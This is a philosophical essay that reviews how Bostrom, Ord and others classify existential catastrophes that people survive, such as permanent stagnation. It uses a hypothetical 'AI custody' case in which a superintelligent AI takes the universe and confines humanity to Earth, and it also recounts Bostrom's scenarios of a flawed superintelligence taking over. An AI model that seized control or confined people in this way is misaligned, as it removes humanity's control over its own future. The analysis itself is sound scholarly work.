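# Permanent stagnation as a kind of existential catastrophe, and whether human survival under AI custody belongs to it

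## What is an existential catastrophe that people survive?

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity early or permanently destroys most of what its future could have been worth. The idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote about existential risk, the chance of such an event. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom 2002) defines it as a risk that, if things went badly, would wipe out "Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

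Curtailed potential is harder to explain than annihilation, because a future can fit that description while everyone in it is alive, fed and healthy.

Bostrom classified risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, or the whole world) and by how severe they are, which he graded as either endurable or terminal. For one person, a stolen car is endurable and a fatal crash is terminal. For a group, a recession is endurable and genocide is terminal. Existential risks are those that are terminal for humankind as a whole.

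A terminal outcome in this scheme can leave its victims alive. It either annihilates them or cripples them for good, radically reducing their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to. Bostrom's examples for a single person are death, severe and permanent brain damage, and a life sentence in prison. For a whole people he adds permanent enslavement. A prisoner serving life may eat well, get medical care when he needs it and die at ninety, but he has still lost most of the life he could have had. If all of humanity and all its descendants were in that position, it would be an existential catastrophe even if it killed no one.

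Bostrom gave an example of roughly this kind, in which a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world when surveillance or mind-control technology can protect its government against any revolt. Such a government could hold back human development forever. He pointed to Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are comfortable, drugged and mostly content. He classed the case as a "crunch", his term for a future in which human life continues but stops developing further.

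### Potential, maturity and lock-in

Of the three most important terms in this literature, "potential" is the hardest to define. Bostrom's 2002 definition uses the word without saying exactly what it covers. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* reports that he understands potential as the set of all futures that remain open to humanity, including things that nobody yet has the means to achieve. He deliberately left open exactly how this set determines the amount of potential.

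On this understanding, an event can destroy potential without making anything worse today, as long as it closes off the good futures. Ord's book *The precipice* (2020) summarizes the idea: "Losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures."

Ord gives the example of a child whose parents decide not to educate it. For years the child does not suffer, but the decision may already have settled most of its adult life. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a passage in which Ord applies the same reasoning to civilization. He argues that if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state, then anything that locks in that state is an existential catastrophe. His example is an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress.

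Because that argument rests on an "if", someone who thinks the present state is already about as good as things can get has no reason to accept its conclusion. Ord thinks the gap between the present and what is possible is enormous. In a 2019 talk, he said that the Earth should stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and that a humanity able to travel further might have trillions of years and billions of worlds to explore. He was describing a possibility and did not predict that people would achieve it.

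The word "irrevocable" matters just as much, because it excludes temporary pauses. Ord recommends that humanity, once it is safe, take as long as it needs to think about which future it wants before committing to one. He calls this the long reflection. A civilization that stopped expanding for ten thousand years to think would lose some time, but the good futures would still be open to it afterward.

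Technological maturity is Bostrom's term for a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Present-day humanity is nowhere near it. The term describes only what a civilization is able to do, and a mature civilization might use its powers well or for something worthless. Discussions of survivable catastrophe often use maturity as a fixed standard for measuring a civilization that has stopped advancing. For example, a society that levels off at twice present-day wealth has made progress but may still be far below maturity.

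Lock-in turns a bad period into a permanent loss. *What is lock-in* quotes Stafforini and Vandermerwe's definition, by which a feature of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The definition requires high probability rather than certainty, which is sensible, since nobody living under a regime could be certain that it will last.

History contains weak forms of lock-in. Religious practices and political institutions can last for centuries, partly because people can preserve and copy a scripture or a constitution exactly. But the people who enforce the text waver in their loyalty and eventually die, and their children read it differently. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes how advanced AI could remove this source of change, by giving a regime enforcers whose values stay fixed and by letting people make binding commitments of indefinite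 length. If the regime also governs the whole world, no rival state remains to defeat it or show its subjects an alternative. The physicist Jess Riedel, whose definition also appears in *What is lock-in*, describes the limiting case as an AI with unchanging values that is the single decision-making agency at the top of the world order.

### How it differs from extinction and from a disaster people recover from

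Writers often say "existential catastrophe" when they mean extinction. The two come apart in both directions.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, begins with the simplest definition, that an existential catastrophe is the extinction of the human species, and finds it inadequate. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe has to lie in dying out *early*. And the end of the biological species need not be a loss from an impartial point of view if Homo sapiens slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to some other kind of being with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. "Humanity" in these definitions therefore includes humanity's descendants, a point that *Are existential risks just about humanity* develops from Ord's remarks.

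This report is mainly concerned with existential catastrophes that don't cause extinction. Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, lists three examples. In the first, a nuclear war or pandemic leaves a small population living at subsistence level, and advanced civilization never returns. In the second, an oppressive regime uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world, and most people who live after that have bad lives. In the third, extreme climate change massively and permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support, but doesn't make extinction come sooner. In each case humanity survives but loses a great deal of future well-being.

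She also observes that some ethical views do not regard early extinction as enormously bad, or even as bad at all. One reason is that extinction prevents people from existing, and it is disputed whether failing to bring happy people into existence harms anybody. Someone who holds such a view can still regard a permanent world tyranny as a catastrophe of the highest order, because real people would live under it. These cases should therefore not be treated as secondary to extinction.

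Greaves partly sympathizes with readers who find the word "existential" odd for events that do not threaten anyone's existence. She keeps it for continuity with earlier work, and most of the field has done the same.

Existential catastrophes also differ from disasters that humanity gets over. Bostrom counts a world war fought with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style Reich that lasts ten years, as endurable on the global scale because humanity as a whole could eventually recover. He adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable, and that such events would be terminal for many individuals and persecuted groups.

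In his talk, Ord described a "world in chains", a totalitarian regime that rules everywhere and can maintain itself indefinitely. It could have the same laws, police and prisons as the ten-year Reich and differ only in how long it lasts. Humanity recovers from the horror of a regime that falls after a decade, but one that never falls is an existential catastrophe. A large asteroid impact, by contrast, would be a catastrophe of plain extinction. Bostrom thought the asteroid would have to be more than a kilometre across, and probably three to ten, to kill everyone.

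A death toll is therefore a poor guide to whether something is an existential catastrophe. Bostrom and the physicist Milan Ćirković loosely define a "global catastrophe" as an event that seriously damages human well-being around the world, a definition that *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* repeats. An event that killed ten million people would meet this definition, but one that killed ten thousand would not. Most global catastrophes on this scale are not existential. An influenza pandemic that killed ten million people, for example, would leave humanity's long-term prospects roughly unchanged.

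Some existential catastrophes, on the other hand, would not register on the scale. Ord describes "desired dystopias", which come about because many people at the time want them. One of his examples is a world that commits itself for ever to a single fundamentalist religion. Such a change need not involve a war or a slump, and possibly nobody living through it would think of it as a disaster.

### The AI custody case

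In nearly all of the standard examples, people live badly and have also lost a better future. The survivors in Greaves's post-war world are poor, and they have lost the future they might have had. The subjects of Ord's world in chains are oppressed, and their descendants always will be. This makes it hard to tell how much of the horror comes from each harm. A cleaner example would be a world where people live decent lives but have lost the better future they might have had.

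Suppose a superintelligent AI, a system far more capable than any human or human institution, becomes so powerful that no person, government or alliance could resist it. It leaves the Earth to humans and uses the rest of the reachable universe, meaning every star and galaxy that a spacecraft from Earth could ever get to, for its own ends. It keeps one billion people on Earth healthy and safe for as long as the planet stays habitable, assumed to be about a billion years.

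The AI also bars people from doing AI research, building advanced technology, enhancing their bodies or minds, or settling beyond the Earth. People cannot repeal these rules, and the AI does not relax them. "AI custody" is a fair name for the arrangement because the AI both protects people and confines them.

A few features of the case need spelling out.

One billion is roughly an eighth of the people alive now. The case does not include a cause for the decline, and it is better to suppose that the population fell gradually through low birth rates. If the AI had killed seven billion people, that would be a separate atrocity, and it would distract from the question of what the survivors had lost.

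The future under custody would be large by any familiar standard. If the population stays at a billion for a billion years, and each person lives for a hundred years, ten million billion people will live in total. Ord estimates that about a hundred billion people have already lived and died, so the AI would look after roughly a hundred thousand times that number. This future can be called a catastrophe only by comparison with something much larger.

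The case also doesn't specify what the AI does with everything else. It might use whole galaxies for some purpose that no human would care about, or fill them with minds that live wonderfully. Greaves notes that even an AI without feelings could avert the catastrophe, from an impartial point of view, if it created large numbers of beings whose lives went well. Bostrom's phrase "Earth-originating intelligent life" raises a similar difficulty, since on a generous reading it includes an AI built on Earth.

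Published scenarios come close to this one. The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* describes twelve possible futures with advanced AI, which *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises for the Future of Life Institute. In "Benevolent Dictator", everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing. The custody case does not depend on whether people approve. They may be grateful, resentful or, after a few thousand generations, unaware that life could be different.

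Two milder variants help to show which part of the arrangement does the damage.

In the solar-system variant, humans may use any technology and change themselves however they like, but they must stay within the solar system. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* treats a similar outcome as likely if AI development continues on its current course. In that outcome, people survive and only their resources limit their quality of life, but they have just a tiny share of the universe's resources. The "disempowerment" in the title is the irreversible loss of human control over the future, which can happen even to people who live very well.

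In the dangerous-technology variant, the AI forbids only technologies that could cause disaster, and science and culture otherwise go on. How mild this is depends on how many technologies the AI forbids. A ban on engineered plagues would deprive humanity of very little. But the AI decides what to ban, and a sufficiently cautious AI might find danger in most of the technologies humanity still needs to reach technological maturity, which would bring the variant closer to full custody.

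All three versions raise the questions of which category of existential catastrophe the case belongs to, if any, and how much value it loses compared with the future humanity might otherwise have had. Answering one question does not answer the other. Two people could agree that full custody is a clear case of permanent stagnation and still disagree by many orders of magnitude about the size of the loss, because one counts the trillions of people who will never live around other stars and the other counts only the billion who are doing quite well on Earth.

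## How did Bostrom define crunches and permanent stagnation?

Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 classifications of existential catastrophes both include a category in which people survive but stop developing for good. He called it a "crunch" in the first and "permanent stagnation" in the second. Though similar, the two definitions measure development against different standards, so some futures count as catastrophes of this kind under only one of them.

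### The 2002 scheme

Bostrom distinguished four categories in 2002. He borrowed their names from T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending with a whimper and from the title of the philosopher John Earman's book on general relativity.

In a bang, a relatively sudden disaster, accidental or deliberate, wipes out intelligent life from Earth. In a crunch, human life continues in some form, but humanity permanently loses its potential to develop into "posthumanity". In a shriek, humanity reaches some form of posthumanity, but only "an extremely narrow band of what is possible and desirable". In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but evolves, slowly and irrevocably, until the things people value have vanished or survive only in minuscule amounts.

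Every category except the bang therefore depends on what "posthumanity" means. Bostrom describes it in a footnote as a society of technologically highly enhanced beings that humans might one day be able to become. These beings would have much greater intellectual and physical capacities than present-day people and much longer lives, but he doesn't say how much greater or longer.

The scheme has a small gap. If birth rates fell and humanity died out over a few thousand years without ever enhancing anyone, the extinction would be too slow for a bang. It wouldn't be a whimper, because no posthuman civilization had arisen, and it would fit badly under crunches, because human life would not continue. Bostrom mentions a gradual loss of human fertility but sets it aside as too unlikely to cause a terminal disaster, so the gap probably didn't trouble him.

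### What could cause a crunch

Bostrom introduces crunches with the example of a primitive society that lives on but never regains present-day technology. Some people might survive an all-out nuclear war, but if modern civilization collapsed, it is not completely certain that it would rise again. He then lists five potential causes of a crunch.

The first crunch Bostrom lists is resource depletion or ecological destruction. In the case he describes, running short of resources leads to a crunch only if some other cataclysm first destroys existing technology. The survivors then try to rebuild in worse conditions than their ancestors had, since the most easily exploited coal, oil and minerals are gone. Bostrom adds that if plenty of information about present-day technology survived, rebuilding could be easier than building was the first time.

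The next cause is a misguided world government "or another static social equilibrium" that stops technological progress. Bostrom's example of such a government is the fundamentalist regime mentioned above, with its surveillance or mind-control technology. Later writers pay less attention to the rest of the entry, though it widens the category a good deal, because it means progress can stop without anyone banning it. Bostrom points out that many regions struggle to build institutions that can support high growth, and that in many places progress has stood still or gone backward for long periods. He concludes that economic and technological progress may be less inevitable than it looks.

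These historical cases were all local. In a short entry for a 2009 reference book, also called *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom writes that when a country's policies stopped its growth, other countries kept developing until they had enough of an advantage to invade it or force it to reform. A "singleton", his term for a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level, would have no such rivals. Past stagnation is therefore decent evidence that a society can get stuck but poor evidence about a whole world.

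The entry on "dysgenic" pressures has aged worst. "Dysgenic" is an old term for influences that worsen a population's hereditary qualities. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that advanced society may depend on a large enough fraction of its people being intellectually talented, and that people with greater intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children in some places. He suggested that if this selection continued long enough, humans might evolve into a more fertile and less intelligent species.

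He then gave three reasons not to take this seriously as a threat. First, IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), when the argument implies they should have fallen, though Bostrom added that it was unsettled whether the rise reflected real gains in important intellectual functions. Second, genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Third, human evolution is so slow that other developments would make the issue moot long before it had any significant effect. The third reason is enough on its own, because a process that needs many generations cannot do much to a civilization that Bostrom expected to transform itself much sooner. If that transformation never came, something else would have to explain why.

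The position of "dysgenic" pressures in the middle of the list is therefore a little strange. Bostrom says he tried to rank the risks in each category by approximate probability, yet this one is above technological arrest, to which he raises no objection.

Bostrom describes technological arrest in a single sentence, saying that the transition to a posthuman world might prove so difficult technologically that humanity never manages it. Nobody would have done anything wrong, and Bostrom notes elsewhere in the paper that one could not properly say that human activities had caused it. It is the only named cause of a crunch that involves no collapse, oppression or decline, since people keep trying but don't succeed.

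The fifth cause is "something unforeseen", a catch-all that he adds to each of his four categories.

In 2002, Bostrom judged a crunch much less probable than a bang. He advised readers to keep the possibility in mind without letting it dominate their thinking, and to look at it more closely if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He wrote that shrieks appeared to have substantial probability. He gave no figure for any single category, but he thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster as a whole below 25%. These estimates, which he presented as subjective, help to explain why the paper has eleven entries on bangs and only a few hundred words on crunches.

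### Where a superintelligence belonged in 2002

The 2002 paper lists "flawed superintelligence" among the shrieks, though a reader interested in AI custody would probably look among the crunches. The entry describes a badly programmed superintelligence that takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given by mistake.

Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs, for the case in which its goals lead it to annihilate humankind. In his example, a machine given a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The same programming error can thus produce either category, depending on what the machine does to people and what sort of world it builds.

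Bostrom splits world governments in a similar way. A regime that prevents humanity from ever becoming posthuman causes a crunch. But he also lists a "repressive totalitarian global regime" under shrieks, which rules a posthuman world and chooses to realize only a small part of the good that world could contain. A small group might set up such a regime by controlling the first superintelligence and selecting its goals. The two governments could be equally intolerant and equally permanent, but they differ in how far technology had advanced before they stopped further change.

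The case closest to AI custody is in a footnote to the catch-all entry for crunches. There Bostrom imagines a superintelligence whose faulty programming leads it to stop humanity from ever advancing, and he doubts that this would be a whimper. It could be one, he writes, only if the machine were so limited that it did not amount to a form of posthumanity. If it did, the outcome would be a shriek.

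"Whimper" is almost certainly a slip for "crunch". The footnote belongs to the list of crunches, and a whimper can happen only after a posthuman civilization has arisen, which the footnote's condition rules out. "Whimper" appears in both the original journal text and the later version on Bostrom's website.

With that correction the footnote makes sense, but its condition is hard to meet. The AI must be powerful enough to hold back a whole species indefinitely, yet too limited to count as posthuman. The condition also makes the category depend on what kind of AI is in control. Humans might live exactly the same lives under a limited AI and under a superintelligent one, but Bostrom would call the first outcome a crunch and the second a shriek. He evidently thought a superintelligence could be a form of posthumanity even if no human had become one, which goes beyond his own definition of the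 word.

### The plateau in 2009

Between the two classifications, Bostrom (2009) wrote *The Future of Humanity*, an essay that sorts all possible futures, good ones included, into four families: extinction, recurrent collapse, plateau and posthumanity. The sorting depends on the level of technological development that humanity reaches and whether it stays there. His diagrams show the "human condition" as a horizontal band with a posthuman condition above it, and each family as a line that stays inside the band or leaves it.

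In a plateau, technology permanently levels off before the human condition changes fundamentally. Bostrom describes two versions, one in which technology stops close to its current level and another in which it first advances well beyond that level.

Bostrom finds the first version implausible because humanity would have to reach its final condition during a period of exceptionally fast change. He calculates that if the world economy kept growing at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. The second version avoids that coincidence, but something would still have to stop development later, and Bostrom considers what that could be.

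Bostrom thinks physical law is not a plausible barrier, since the known laws seem to permit posthuman forms of organization and the technologies for building them. Technical difficulty is more plausible, but only if the technology is so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build it by trial and error or test its parts separately. A long series of hard but feasible steps would only delay humanity. The barrier would also have to block every route to a posthuman condition, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence, and Bostrom thinks that unlikely. This treatment of technological arrest is considerably fuller than the one sentence he gave it in 2002, and less favourable to the idea.

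The remaining possibility is that humanity in some sense decides to stop developing. Bostrom asks how enough people would come to want this, how they would impose it on every country and underground movement, and how the decision would last for tens of thousands of years. He adds that whatever enforces the halt must not itself create a posthuman condition. If a government used powerful mind-control technology to change everybody's motives, or steered human development through intensive global surveillance, the human condition might already have changed so much that it would count as posthuman.

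Bostrom's objection is awkward for him because surveillance and mind control kept the world government stable in his 2002 example of a crunch. If the objection is right, that government may have caused a shriek rather than a crunch. But he doesn't entirely give up the example. Later in the essay, he says that complete stasis might result from a very stable political system with greatly increased powers of surveillance and population control. Separately, he has doubts about whether any plateau could last over very long periods.

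The trouble comes from how broadly Bostrom defines "posthuman" in this essay. A condition qualifies if it has at least one of six features: a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, near-complete control by most people over their own sensory input for most of the time, a large fraction of people with cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum, psychological suffering becoming rare, or any other change as profound as these. He concedes that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and says that it does not require anyone to modify human nature.

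By this standard, the society in Huxley's *Brave New World* may well be posthuman, since its citizens rarely suffer. But in 2002 Bostrom used the novel as his well-known example of a society that never becomes posthuman. The definition is therefore not much use for deciding which societies belong in that category, since it may exclude the standard example.

One idea in the essay, the "Technological Completion Conjecture," does point toward Bostrom's later scheme. It holds that unless scientific and technological development efforts effectively cease, humanity will eventually obtain all the important basic capabilities that any possible technology could provide. The choice of which research to fund would affect only when humanity gets each one. Bostrom describes ways the conjecture could be false. For example, a technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with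 unlimited time. Still, the conjecture describes a natural end point for technology that doesn't depend on what sort of beings use it.

### The 2013 scheme

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes that end point, technological maturity, the new standard and sorts existential risks into four classes by whether humanity reaches it and what happens if it does.

Human extinction means that humanity dies out before reaching maturity. Permanent stagnation means that it survives but never reaches maturity. Flawed realization means that it reaches maturity in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. "Dismally" means that humanity can realize only a small part of the value it could otherwise have had, and "irremediably" means that nobody can feasibly put this right later. Subsequent ruination means that humanity reaches maturity with good prospects, but later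 developments permanently ruin them.

Permanent stagnation has three forms. In an unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above the present level but far below technological maturity. In a recurrent collapse, civilization collapses and recovers in an endless cycle.

The last of these, repeated collapse, comes from the 2009 essay, where Bostrom explains why a convincing scenario is hard to construct. The cause has to be strong enough to bring down global civilization every time but never strong enough to kill everyone. Later civilizations must also be unable to learn to counteract it, or the cycle would eventually end. He also doubted unrecovered collapse, writing that it would clearly be an existential disaster but that it was hard to think of a plausible collapse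 that the species survived and that made rebuilding permanently impossible. This is a marked change of emphasis from 2002, when he introduced crunches with the example of a failed recovery.

Flawed realization has two forms. In an unconsummated realization, humanity develops mature technology but fails to use it well. Bostrom's example is a world where machines without consciousness have replaced biological intelligence. Such a world might be immensely rich and capable, but nobody would be there to enjoy it. In an ephemeral realization, humanity uses its mature technology well at first, but the way it reached maturity means the good state is bound to decay. This might happen if a civilization splits into competing factions that waste the universe's resources in a race to colonize it.

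Comparing the definitions gives a rough correspondence between the old categories and the new ones.

| 2002 | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Bang | Extinction | Human extinction |
| Crunch in which society never regains its technology | Collapse without rebuilding | Permanent stagnation (unrecovered collapse) |
| Crunch through a static society or technological arrest | Plateau | Permanent stagnation (plateauing) |
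| No separate entry | Recurrent collapse | Permanent stagnation (recurrent collapse) |
| Shriek | Posthumanity, of a poor kind | Flawed realization, mostly unconsummated |
| Whimper through the gradual erosion of values | Posthumanity that goes wrong | Flawed realization (ephemeral), if the decay was unavoidable from the start |
| Whimper through conquest by aliens | Posthumanity, later lost | Subsequent ruination |

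The rows don't match exactly. The 2013 scheme no longer requires extinction to be sudden, so it also covers a humanity that slowly dwindles away, which the earlier scheme missed. Whimpers changed most, because the scheme now separates civilizations that were doomed by the way they reached maturity from those that had good prospects and lost them.

Permanent stagnation and premature extinction still overlap, because every stagnant humanity will eventually die out before reaching maturity, which is also the definition of premature extinction. The two classes stay distinct only if "survives" means surviving for a very long time, and Bostrom doesn't say how long. A society that stagnated for a billion years and then perished with the Earth would most naturally count as stagnant, while one that stagnated for a century before a plague killed everyone would count as extinct.

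### Who counts as humanity, and when it is mature

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom still uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, but he adds in note 13 that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. On a natural reading, this definition would include an AI built on Earth if it had those capacities, but exclude dolphins, which lack them as far as anyone knows.

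In note 14, Bostrom says a civilization can be mature without using, or even having built, every advanced technology. It is enough that the civilization could easily and quickly develop and deploy any it lacked if it decided to. A sufficiently powerful civilization of superintelligent machines would therefore already count as mature if it could rapidly invent whatever technology it was missing.

Under the two notes, if the ruling AI is part of "humanity" and could quickly develop any feasible technology, then "humanity" in Bostrom's sense has reached maturity, even though every human being is forbidden to reach it. AI custody would then not meet the definition of permanent stagnation. The 2002 footnote has the same difficulty, since the category there also depended on how capable the AI was.

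### What changed when maturity replaced posthumanity

The obvious change from 2002 to 2013 is that the standard now concerns what a civilization can do rather than what its members have become. If a people could double their lifespans or their intelligence whenever they liked, but almost all declined, they would be hard to classify under the 2002 definition, because they would not have become posthuman but nothing would have thwarted their potential to do so. Under the 2013 definition they would count as mature, because note 14 requires only that the technology be within their reach.

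The 2013 definition also sets a higher standard. Imagine a society whose members live for 600 years and are far cleverer than anyone alive today, but whose government has permanently frozen physics and engineering well short of what is feasible. This society has reached posthumanity, so it is not a crunch. It might be a shriek, but that depends on how much of what is desirable it has missed. Under the 2013 definition, it clearly counts as permanent stagnation.

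The change makes the category smaller in one respect. Suppose that greatly enhancing human beings is not feasible. In 2002 this was technological arrest, which Bostrom counted as a crunch. But maturity is relative to the feasible maximum, so if that maximum turns out to be disappointingly low, a civilization that levels off near it has become mature and has not stagnated. This seems to me more than a difference in wording, because an existential catastrophe is a loss of potential, and a future that was never possible was not part of that potential.

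The change also lets more people use the classification. Someone repelled by the idea of enhanced humans had little reason in 2002 to agree that failing to produce them was a disaster, but can at least agree with others on whether a civilization has come close to the limits of feasible technology.

### Descriptive and normative classes

Bostrom calls extinction and permanent stagnation descriptive classes, and flawed realization and subsequent ruination normative ones. An observer with enough information could tell whether intelligent life had died out or stopped short of maturity without any view about what makes a future good. Identifying a flawed realization requires such a view, because the word "dismally" in its definition refers to the share of possible value that a civilization has missed.

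How someone applies the normative classes therefore depends on their values. Bostrom gave an example in his 2002 discussion of shrieks. Suppose a desirable posthuman world must contain as many as possible of the people now alive. Then even a smooth transition to posthumanity eighty years later would be a shriek, unless medicine or cryonics had kept those people from dying first. Someone who doesn't care which individuals enjoy the future would call the same history a success.

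Permanent stagnation doesn't shift in this way, so it always counts as an existential catastrophe, even where life is good. Its definition does not mention welfare. A peaceful world of healthy, contented people who never approach maturity is permanently stagnant, and so is a world of starving people who never approach it. Bostrom had drawn a similar conclusion from his 2002 definitions, under which a failure to develop technological civilization would be an existential disaster. He used it to argue that people should not blame technology for existential risk, since without technology they would have no chance of avoiding a catastrophe.

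That argument will persuade only those who already accept the definition. Both papers define existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, and the 2013 paper specifies its potential for *desirable* development, which is a normative idea. To count a descriptively defined class of outcomes as existential risks, Bostrom needs the further premise that a civilization that never reaches maturity always loses most of the value it could have had. He argues for this mainly on the ground that mature technology could create far more value from far more resources. But the premise is a claim about value, and a person can reject it while agreeing about all the facts.

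Bostrom's definitions therefore treat good lives unevenly. He considers how much value a pleasant but mediocre mature civilization has missed before calling it a catastrophe, but he doesn't do the same for a stagnant civilization, however well its people live.

Bostrom was more open about a parallel assumption in the case of extinction. If it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. Bostrom says that his definition of bangs implicitly assumes that Schopenhauer was wrong. Crunches rest on a similar assumption, that remaining as we are is much worse than becoming posthuman, but it is much easier to find people who disagree with that one.

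## How do other classifications and surveys treat a lasting plateau?

Bostrom counts a permanently stagnant humanity as an existential catastrophe however well its members live. Ord's later classification has no class for stagnation, so a comfortable plateau fits it only awkwardly. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and thirteen co-authors include a civilization that continues much as it is today among several possible futures, and that future may or may not be bad. Researchers who survey people about the dangers of AI often ask about deaths or loss of control, and either kind of question can leave out a plateau.

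### Ord's three classes

Ord's *The precipice* sorts existential catastrophes by what becomes locked in: extinction (a world without humans), unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilization) and unrecoverable dystopia (a world whose civilization is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value"). *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* groups collapse and dystopia as "failed continuation", since humanity survives both.

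Ord then divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them, according to an EA Forum entry. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some people want an enforced one, and most or all people want a desired one. The world in chains is an obvious candidate for the enforced kind, because its rulers want it and their subjects presumably don't. Ord's examples of desired dystopias include the world that commits itself to one fundamentalist religion, a world that never recognizes some serious injustice and so perpetuates it forever, and a world where people deliberately replace themselves with something much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel, without realizing what they have lost.

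Bostrom has a case similar to Ord's machine example, but he classifies it as flawed realization because the machines have mature technology. Ord's classes, unlike Bostrom's, don't depend on technology, so he would put a worthless civilization that spans the galaxy in the same class as a worthless one that never left Earth.

Bostrom's permanent stagnation has no single counterpart in Ord's scheme. His unrecovered collapse matches Ord's unrecoverable collapse almost exactly. The endless cycle of collapse and recovery is harder to place, since civilization exists for part of every cycle. In a plateau, civilization exists the whole time, so under Ord's scheme the future is either an unrecoverable dystopia or not an existential catastrophe.

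Ord counts one kind of plateau as an existential catastrophe: a world that irrevocably gives up further technological progress. In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, he admits that it may seem strange to call something a catastrophe merely because it falls far short of the best outcome. He answers by comparing it to leaving a child uneducated.

The comparison shows how a popular decision can still wrong someone, because the parents choose and the child has to live with the result. A generation that renounced technology would likewise choose for all its descendants.

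But the comparison doesn't show how large the loss is. We know roughly what an education adds to a life because we can observe educated people. We can't observe a more advanced civilization, so the comparison cannot replace Ord's claim that the gap is enormous.

### Is a comfortable plateau a dystopia?

Whether a lasting plateau counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what Ord's phrase "little or no value" means. Suppose ten billion people live decent lives on Earth for several hundred million years, with no prospect of anything grander. By ordinary standards that future contains an enormous amount of value, and few people would call its form terrible. If Ord's phrase describes how good a civilization is in itself, this one is not a dystopia. It has not gone extinct or collapsed either, so it would not be an existential catastrophe.

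The EA Forum's entry defines a dystopia as a civilization "devoid of most value". If that phrase refers to the share of achievable value that a civilization realizes, a world on a lasting plateau might easily qualify, but the wording also allows another reading.

Ord's other remarks favour the comparison with what was achievable. He says that any existential catastrophe destroys the greater part of humanity's potential and leaves very little, though he leaves the exact threshold vague. His example of renounced technology would also make no sense on the other reading, since it freezes a civilization roughly as good as the present one. Ord probably counts a comfortable plateau, provided it falls far enough short of what was achievable, and has only the label "unrecoverable dystopia" for it. The label is a poor one because readers won't expect a dystopia to be full of contented people living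 in comfort.

The subdivisions don't help much, because a plateau could fall under any of them. If people kept trying to advance but the technology proved too difficult, the plateau would be an undesired dystopia, because nobody wanted it. If a government banned research against most people's wishes, it would be an enforced dystopia. If people voted to stop for good, it would be a desired one. These worlds might have the same technology, wealth and average happiness. The labels depend on who wanted the outcome, which is useful for working out how it might come about or whom to blame, but doesn't directly affect how much anyone has lost.

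Bostrom's class of permanent stagnation is descriptive, whereas "unrecoverable dystopia" also requires an observer to decide what is valuable. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* makes the general point that whether a scenario is an existential catastrophe depends on one's values, because they determine what would count as fulfilling humanity's potential. The dystopia label seems more honest than Bostrom's, since anyone who applies it has to make that value judgement openly.

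### Plateaus that nobody enforces

Another difference concerns futures in which humanity could advance but never does. For example, a comfortable society might lose interest in new technology. Research remains legal, the libraries stay open, and any generation could start again, but none does, and eventually the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

By Bostrom's 2013 definition this is permanent stagnation, since humanity survived for a very long time and never reached maturity. The case is less clear under Ord's definition, because an existential catastrophe must destroy potential, and here the good futures stayed open almost to the end. Convergence Analysis likewise distinguishes losing potential from keeping it without using it well, and regards only the loss as an existential catastrophe. On that view the society wasted its chances, and the catastrophe came only when it became too late to leave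 the planet.

Bostrom may not really disagree. His broader definition of existential risk also refers to destroying potential, which is hard to reconcile with a class of permanent stagnation that includes people who could have advanced but didn't. AI custody avoids this difficulty because the AI prevents people from advancing.

A plateau can also be hard to date. Ord dates a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may be long before the consequences arrive. In his climate change example, people alive now might make unavoidable a disaster that only their descendants would experience. By the same reasoning, a plateau would date from the moment when the halt in progress became irreversible. A treaty banning research has a clear date, but perhaps nobody could say in which year repealing it became impossible.

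Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, object that research on existential risk has concentrated too much on discrete events that lead directly to disaster. They largely accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes are bad and classify the causes instead. Their categories are hazards, which are external sources of danger; vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses within human society; and exposures, which are the points at which a hazard can reach society. A pandemic virus, for example, is a hazard, and distrust of the authorities is a vulnerability. This classification suits stagnation better than a list of hazards alone would, because Bostrom's "static social equilibrium", in which progress stops without anyone banning it, has no obvious external hazard and consists almost entirely of internal weakness. Classifying the causes cannot establish whether the resulting plateau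 is a catastrophe, and Liu and colleagues do not use it for that purpose.

### Baum and colleagues' trajectories

In *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) begin with the paths that civilization might take and consider ethics separately. They define a trajectory as the path of human civilization over the whole period in which it could continue to exist, and they draw it as a graph of civilization's size over time. They deliberately leave "size" undefined because population, economic output and quality of life could each give a different picture, and some of these measures may not apply to a civilization of machines.

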